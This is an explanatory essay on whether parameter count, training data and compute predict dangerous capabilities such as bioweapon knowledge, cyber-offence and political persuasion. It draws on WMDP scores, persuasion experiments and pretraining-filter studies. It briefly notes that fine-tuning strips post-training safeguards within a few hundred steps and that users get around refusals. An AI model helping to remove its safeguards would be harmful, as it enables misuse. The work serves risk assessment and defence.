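# Which scale metrics predict dangerous capabilities in language models

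## What are the scale metrics, and what would it mean for one to predict danger?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The same model can summarise a contract, write software and explain a laboratory method. Some of these abilities are dangerous. A model that finds mistakes in software can find ones an attacker could exploit, and a model that can explain virology may help someone working on a pathogen.

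Testing directly for dangerous capabilities takes time and specialist staff, and is impossible before a model exists. Developers, researchers and governments therefore also rely on cruder measures: a model's size, the amount of text and computation used to train it, and its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. European law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether these measures predict danger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by measure and by hazard.

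### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Parameter count (N) is the usual measure of a model's size, but mixture-of-experts models have two such counts. In these models, parts of the network are divided into many parallel blocks ("experts"), and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Total parameters are all the values in the model, while active parameters are the ones used to process any one piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones (DeepSeek, 2024).

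Developers count training data (D) in tokens, which are pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used about 16 billion words of web text, which became about 23 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per word. DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 650 times as many.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which here are mostly multiplications and additions. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate.

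For most language models, a short formula gives training compute closely enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter when the model trains on a single token. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) sets out the derivation step by step. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to reduce the error in the prediction. This takes two calculations: how the error would change with each parameter, and how it would change with the inputs to each layer, which is used to carry the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds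 four and brings the total to six.

D counts every token processed, including repeats, so text that a developer runs through the model four times counts four times. The version of the formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of unique tokens by the number of passes. The formula omits part of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted part grows with the length of the passages but is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula with a fuller count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the fuller count 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%.

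For DeepSeek-V3 the sum is:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone who used total parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times the correct figure, and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reached. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run, on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Erben and colleagues put the peak of the closely related H100 near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, and roughly double that for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used in much of its training. The chips would therefore have run at between a sixth and a third of their peak. The usual range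 is 20% to 60%, so the estimate is believable, if a little low.

Because C is a product, very different models can have the same C. Chinchilla (2022) had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would have the same training compute but use about a tenth as much compute to produce each token. Developers often choose the smaller model for that reason, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Parameter count, data and compute are therefore three separate candidates for predicting danger, even though any two of them determine the third.

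### What happens after the main training run

Pre-training is the main run, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is all later training before release. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well.

DeepSeek used 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million training chip-hours for post-training, less than 0.2%. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would still leave it out of the official count, because it is usually a small share of the total and downstream developers may repeat it many times. The European AI Act, by contrast, lists fine-tuning among the activities to include. Including post-training barely changes DeepSeek-V3's total, even though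 it may change the model's abilities considerably. DeepSeek also used post-training to transfer reasoning skills from another of its models, R1, and the total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations excludes the computation that produced R1. These figures are from 2024, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes a growing shift of effort towards post-training.

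Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer or act. It involves only the forward pass, so it is about 2N FLOP per token, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a hundred attempts at the same problem take a hundred times that. The user or operator decides how much to use. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on one of a hundred with no change to its parameters, so its level of ability depends on the amount of inference compute.

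### Capability, propensity and harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds. One is cyber-offence, which covers finding flaws in computer systems, writing code to exploit them and evading detection once inside. Weapons acquisition includes practical help with making a biological weapon, and persuasion includes shifting people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods. The paper focuses on harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

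They also separated what a model can do from its propensity, which is how readily it uses a harmful ability, whether at a user's request or unprompted. A model may be able to write a working exploit and still refuse nearly everyone who asks. For the exploit to cause actual harm, somebody has to want it, obtain it and find a system that is still vulnerable. Uplift, which comes between the model's behavior and actual harm, is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model provides very little uplift if it only repeats a textbook the person already owns.

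Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, give some idea of how far these come apart. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards, measuring what each model knew, how well it held out against a user who kept pressing, and how usable its answers were when it gave in. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they held out, and the correlations between the three measures were only weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56. Twelve models is a small sample. The automated grader also scored well above the human experts, so Jin and colleagues used it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. Still, the result makes it unlikely that any one number could stand for all three. (Their own definition of dangerous capability is broader than the one used here, since it takes in resistance to pressure, which belongs under propensity.)

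Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or a failure of control. This rule can overstate risk, because a model that knows hazardous facts may never pass them on, but its caution is sensible for judging scale metrics. Users find ways around refusals, and anyone who holds a copy of the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing. Size and training compute also have a plausible connection to what a model can do, but a much less obvious one to what it will agree to do.

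### General benchmarks and hazard tests

General benchmarks test broad ability and were not designed to measure danger. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA has difficult graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU and 59.1% on GPQA.

A hazard test measures a particular dangerous capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing yields 25% because each question has four options. A sample question on the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of model tests, is about which of four substances might make a bacterium more harmful.

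A public list of the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so the designers wrote questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms a component of the sensitive material. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attack might proceed, stage by stage, and then wrote the questions. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. To test whether the public questions still track the knowledge that matters, Li and colleagues compared two models' scores on them with their scores on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to be conclusive.

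A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but Li and colleagues themselves pointed out that a model that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP measures knowledge, not skill at carrying out a task, and it contains nothing on political persuasion.

Ordinary exams and hazard tests also measure some of the same knowledge. MMLU, for example, has sections on virology and computer security. When Li and colleagues altered a 7-billion-parameter model to remove hazardous knowledge, its scores on those two sections fell steeply, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

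### How to judge a predictor

A useful metric should rank models correctly by danger, and this can be tested within one family, across developers and across years. The easiest test is within a family, a series of models that one developer built with similar data and methods but at different sizes. Comparing models across developers is harder because the data, design and post-training all differ. Comparing them across years raises another problem, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. An amount of compute that marked out the most capable models in one year may describe an ordinary model a few years later. A metric that works within a family may therefore not work across developers or years.

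Laws and company policies usually need a cutoff as well as a ranking. A cutoff can miss a dangerous model that falls below it or flag a harmless one above it. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only a better metric reduces both. How much each error matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the cutoff. If the result is a notification and some further testing, a false alarm imposes little burden. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as this kind of first filter, but they do not think compute alone should decide which safeguards a model needs.

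A developer can also estimate training compute before training begins, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. It can't measure test scores until it has a model to test, although it can try to extrapolate them from the scores of smaller models.

Scale metrics also differ in who can check them. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public and run tests on it, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues argue that chip suppliers could help verify training compute without seeing the developer's trade secrets. When some of the inputs are guesses, the hardware method and the 6ND method typically still agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell 10²⁴ from 10²⁵, but not to establish whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. A metric is also more useful if developers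 cannot easily lower it without making the model less capable. Heim and Koessler count this in favour of compute, since with given methods less training generally makes a weaker model.

A strong correlation between a scale metric and a dangerous capability can be misleading, because any two quantities that both rise over time will correlate, whether or not one is a good guide to the other. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, and Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family they tested over 41 months of releases. The table below illustrates the problem with invented figures.

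| Invented model | Year | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Hazard-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 1 | 34% |
| B | 2022 | 2 | 26% |
| C | 2022 | 4 | 30% |
| D | 2024 | 16 | 50% |
| E | 2024 | 32 | 58% |
| F | 2024 | 64 | 48% |
| G | 2026 | 256 | 78% |
| H | 2026 | 512 | 70% |
| I | 2026 | 1,024 | 74% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of compute is 0.93, but compute is a poor guide to which models score higher within a year. If we guess that the model with more compute in each pair has the higher score, we are right for all 27 pairs from different years but only three of the nine pairs from the same year, which is worse than chance. The model with the most compute in a given year never has the highest score that year. The year of release alone correlates with the score at 0.98, so in this example it predicts the score better than compute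 does.

A regulator deciding which of this year's models to examine needs to compare models within a year, and the 0.93 is useless for that. Better evidence comes from models of about the same date, or from a single family in which little but scale varies. However, a weak correlation within a year would not show that compute is irrelevant, because the range is so narrow. In the invented table, compute varies only fourfold within each year but about a thousandfold overall. A model with a hundred times the compute of its contemporaries might well stand out.

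## Does parameter count predict dangerous capabilities?

For a few years after 2020, parameter count was the number people quoted to convey how powerful a language model was. The reason came from a 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes and found that loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as the models grew. With enough data, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the parameter count, so doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5%. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about five times the parameters on less than twice as many tokens.

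OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. DeepMind's Gopher followed in 2021 with 280 billion. Both companies trained their models on about 300 billion tokens, so nearly all the growth from GPT-3 to Gopher was in parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to one equation:

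L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from having too few tokens. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting Gopher into the equation, along with the smaller model they built to test it, Chinchilla, gives:

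| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training data, which more parameters could do little to fix. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same training compute, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%. Ranking the two models by parameter count would therefore have put the weaker one first.

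### Total and active parameters

Chinchilla and Gopher are both dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes parameter count ambiguous as well as unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters and as much memory as one with 671 billion, and there is no reason its abilities should match those of either. The headline figure is usually the total. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, as by far the largest model with downloadable parameters, at 2.8 trillion. Readers cannot tell from that number alone how much computation the model uses per token.

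Whether total or active parameters predict ability better probably depends on the ability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the year a museum opened or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense for memory, since every expert can store facts. Li designed the questions to exclude reasoning, so the result may not apply to a task like writing an exploit.

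### How quickly small models have improved

Parameter count also loses its meaning over time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density, ρ:

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters, and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

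To estimate N̂, they trained six small models on the same text and fitted a curve that predicts loss on the benchmark answers from model size. They then used stronger public models to fit a second curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss. By working backwards through both curves, they converted each model's score into an equivalent size, assuming the reference model trains on a trillion tokens. They applied the method to 29 open models without post-training, using five general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model a year from now would match this year's 100-billion-parameter model, and a legal cutoff based on size would quickly become outdated.

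I would not put much weight on the exact rate.

The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the equivalent sizes of much bigger models are extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues also noted that the rate changes with the benchmarks and the reference model. Their main example is MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model that matched Mistral 7B about four months after its release. MiniCPM comes from their own team, according to Tsinghua University's announcement of the work.

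Li's 2026 test suggests that the densing law holds for some abilities but not others. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on obscure facts rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month for models of a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have predicted 1.29 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about two points a month. A recent small model therefore reasons far better than an old one of the same size, but recalls about as many obscure facts. Li argues that a model can learn to reason more efficiently, but has to store facts such as a museum's founding year in its parameters, which hold only a few bits each.

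Parameter count therefore tracks factual scores much more closely than GPQA Diamond scores. Its logarithm accounted for 91% of the variation in factual scores across 93 open models, but only 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores across 30. The 91% is somewhat inflated because Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. On SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, the figure was still 90%, though for only ten models.

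If this pattern extends to hazardous knowledge, size should matter more for biology, where obscure facts are important, than for cyberattacks, which depend more on reasoning and trial and error. That is a guess, since facts about museums and computer scientists are a weak proxy for virology. A model with a search tool can also look up facts it is too small to store.

Some of the improvement in small models probably comes from longer training rather than better methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers reach with a given amount of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones, while the limit in mathematics kept rising. If the best score for a given amount of compute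 hardly changed while small models improved a lot, developers were probably training small models with more compute. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation).

### Size and political persuasion

Persuasion allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted with 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. The researchers used 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They gave all the open models the same post-training to separate the effect of size from that of tuning. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues, for a total of 720.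 Participants read one message or none, then reported how far they agreed with the policy.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in active parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). But Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which is probably far larger.

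The likely reason is that the smallest models often failed at the basic task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Once they adjusted for that score, size no longer had a significant effect. The two leading models already had perfect scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and did not call it proof, but it suggests that much of the larger models' advantage came from being able to write a coherent argument at all.

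The predicted gain in persuasiveness from even larger models depends on the curve used to extrapolate. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which fitted somewhat worse, implied that much larger models might gain up to five points, which could decide an election.

A single message is also an easy test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied conversations instead. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured scale by training compute, not parameters, and had to list the parameter counts of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as unknown. The two measures can differ, since Qwen1.5-32B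 has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but had nearly the same training compute.

The main effects were as follows.

| Change | Effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the training compute, models post-trained by their developers | +0.32, not distinguishable from zero |
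| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several candidate replies, Llama models | +2.32 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

Scale had a steady effect on persuasiveness when post-training was the same, but no reliable effect among commercial models, which differ in their post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o were of equal scale as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in training compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

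Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The improvement came from generating at least 12 replies at every turn and having a modified GPT-4o pick the best. Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations produced no significant gain. The complete system was therefore much larger than 8 billion parameters, and Hackenburg went a little too far when he said in University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive ones. Perhaps a small model could pick replies nearly as well, but the researchers did not test that.

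More recent commercial models also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranks Claude Sonnet 4 first, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 roughly tied for second, and Grok last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published parameter counts for their models in this comparison, so outsiders cannot properly test whether larger models rank higher.

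### From small models' scores to danger

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argues that rules aimed at large models may miss real threats if small models keep improving. He offers two kinds of evidence. For the first, he collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six general benchmarks and averaged each model's scores. For each date, he took the models whose average was above a given level and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year, close to the rate in the densing law.

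Puri then estimated the hardware an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based each campaign on a real case, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and broke it into pieces of text, images and audio. He measured the computation for each piece on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Most of the campaigns fell largely within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip, and ten V100s would cover the upper estimates.

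These results show that such campaigns are cheap to run, but not that they would work. The simulations assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. He ran no hazard tests. The benchmark trend also depends partly on which models people upload, so many small variants of one good model would lower the typical size even if nothing else improved. Developers may also tune small models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the same warning when it found in 2025 that models able to run on one gaming chip matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer.

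Puri's inference is strongest for persuasion and fraud, where fluent text is most of what an attacker needs. The single-message experiment supports it, since models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial ones. The inference is much weaker for biology. Puri suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little compute, but he gives no evidence about whether a small model could help with it.

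Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that larger models do worse at spotting cyberattacks, because they tend to internally "repair" a corrupted input and so lose the oddity that would have revealed the attack. In the Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order, the representations of normal and malicious web inputs did move closer together as size increased. But the evidence that performance declines is thin. It consists of scores for twelve models from various developers, plotted against total parameters, with one specially tuned model fitted separately. The peak in performance at a middle size also depends on how two quantities combine, which Tan and colleagues assumed rather than derived. And since the task was spotting attacks, a poor score would not show that a large model is less able to carry one out.

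### What size still predicts

Parameter count remains a reasonable guide to capability within one model family. Li cites earlier work on the BLOOM family in which the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts. A developer who finds a worrying ability in a small model has good reason to test larger models in the same family closely.

Size also determines the hardware needed to run a copy of a model. The memory for the parameters, in bytes, is the total number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, reduces that to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 would still need about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, well beyond any home computer. This matters for danger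 because no company can cut off access to a private copy or keep its safeguards in place. Size helps predict how many people could run such a copy, whatever the model is capable of.

Outsiders usually don't know the parameter counts of the leading commercial models. OpenAI published GPT-3's size but withheld GPT-4's, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared the race for parameters to the old race for gigahertz in computer chips. Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models either. Li estimated model sizes from factual knowledge, but the estimates are very rough. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. GPT-4.1 is estimated to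 be twice the size of the later GPT-5.4, although the ranges overlap.

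## Does the amount of training data matter, or what is in it?

A model can store only the facts that its training data contained or implied, no matter how many parameters it has. Training data should therefore be a good guide to hazardous knowledge. But the figure developers usually publish is a token count, which measures how much text there is, not what it is about.

### Why token counts are hard to compare

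A token count is a rough measure even of the amount of training data. Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so the same books can yield different totals. The notes to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of language models, equate a token with about three-quarters of a word in English and about one word in Chinese. At those rates, a trillion tokens would hold about a third more words in Chinese than in English.

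Token counts also mix new text with repeated text. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion was new or part of a second pass. Some text is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment that summarizes the methods behind Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had a language model rephrase factual and mathematical text, which worked better than repeating the originals. The synthetic share is often unknown. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists both that share and the total token count as undisclosed for xAI's Grok-1. Epoch AI gives a total of 6.2 trillion but marks it as speculative.

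A model's size also no longer indicates how many tokens it was trained on. The Chinchilla results implied that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Over-training vs Optimal-training* points out that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 100 times as many. Many developers now do the same because small models are cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent open models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

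| Model | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on almost the same number of tokens, but Llama 3 8B used less than a quarter of the compute of the other two and is a far weaker model. Kimi K2 has fewer training tokens per total parameter than the Chinchilla ratio of 20, but 24 times that ratio per active parameter. The best ratio also varies between models. *On AI Scaling* puts it at 37 for Llama 3.1 405B, and suggests that mixture-of-experts models need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter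 as dense ones.

More text of the same kind also brings diminishing gains. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation, doubling Llama 3 8B's training data to 30 trillion tokens would lower its loss by only about 0.015, while the model's small size accounts for about 0.17 of its loss. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the equation, but there is little doubt that the gains shrink.

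### Deep Ignorance: the same size and compute, different text

To separate the effect of content from that of amount, researchers have to train models that differ only in the content of their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the final 50 billion came from a mix richer in scientific papers and worked instructions.

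The team trained one model on all the data. For the others, it first built a list of suspect terms. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had linked to WMDP's biosecurity questions, and a second pass dropped terms unrelated to biological risk, leaving 6,178. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

The strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the final-stage text. The lighter filter treated the web text the same way, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from harmless biology, which let nearly half of them back in. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list both filters used caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The filtered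 models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to keep the token counts equal.

WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rates each of the four possible answers without seeing the others.

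| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first four rows. The strict filter therefore removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance on the full set of questions, and all of it on the hardest version. General ability barely changed. The lighter filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions is unlikely to explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra practice with the format raised the scores of filtered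 and unfiltered models alike by about two points.

These models are effectively equal in parameter count, token count and training compute. Each took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train, and even the most compute-intensive filter the team tried added less than 1%. A cutoff based on any of these metrics would put the models in the same category, although one knows much more hazardous biology. The close link between size and factual recall in Li's 2026 test therefore probably depends on developers training on broadly similar text. When a developer deliberately removes a subject from the training data, size is a poor guide to what the model knows about it.

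The amount of data still matters when nobody filters it. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than the unfiltered model but was trained on roughly 27 times as many tokens, and it scored 20 points higher on the full WMDP biology set, at 72.4%. This comparison is much less controlled, because Meta also used different data and tuning. The experiment shows that content can outweigh scale for knowledge, but all of these are small models answering exam questions, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

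### How long the ignorance lasts

A gap in an open model's knowledge is only useful if it is hard to fill by further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning usually removes safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted it for more than ten times as long, and fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge.

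*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, given suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text is the real obstacle, because WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That is plausible for sensitive material, but much less so for material already in public journals.

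### Anthropic's experiment and later tests

Anthropic ran a similar test in the same month on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (both ±0.4 points). Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin over chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

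Filtering had a real but small effect, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Anthropic described the model's size only as "medium". A classifier built on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at sorting artificial test documents, but adding it as a second filtering step unexpectedly raised the hazard score slightly, probably because real training documents looked too different from the artificial ones.

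Later work has mostly confirmed the principle, usually by testing a harmless subject instead of a dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either dropped whole documents or hid only the medical words and phrases. An ordinary model could match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one-thirtieth of the training compute under document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth under phrase filtering. Training compute would therefore overstate the phrase-filtered model's training in medicine by a factor of thousands.

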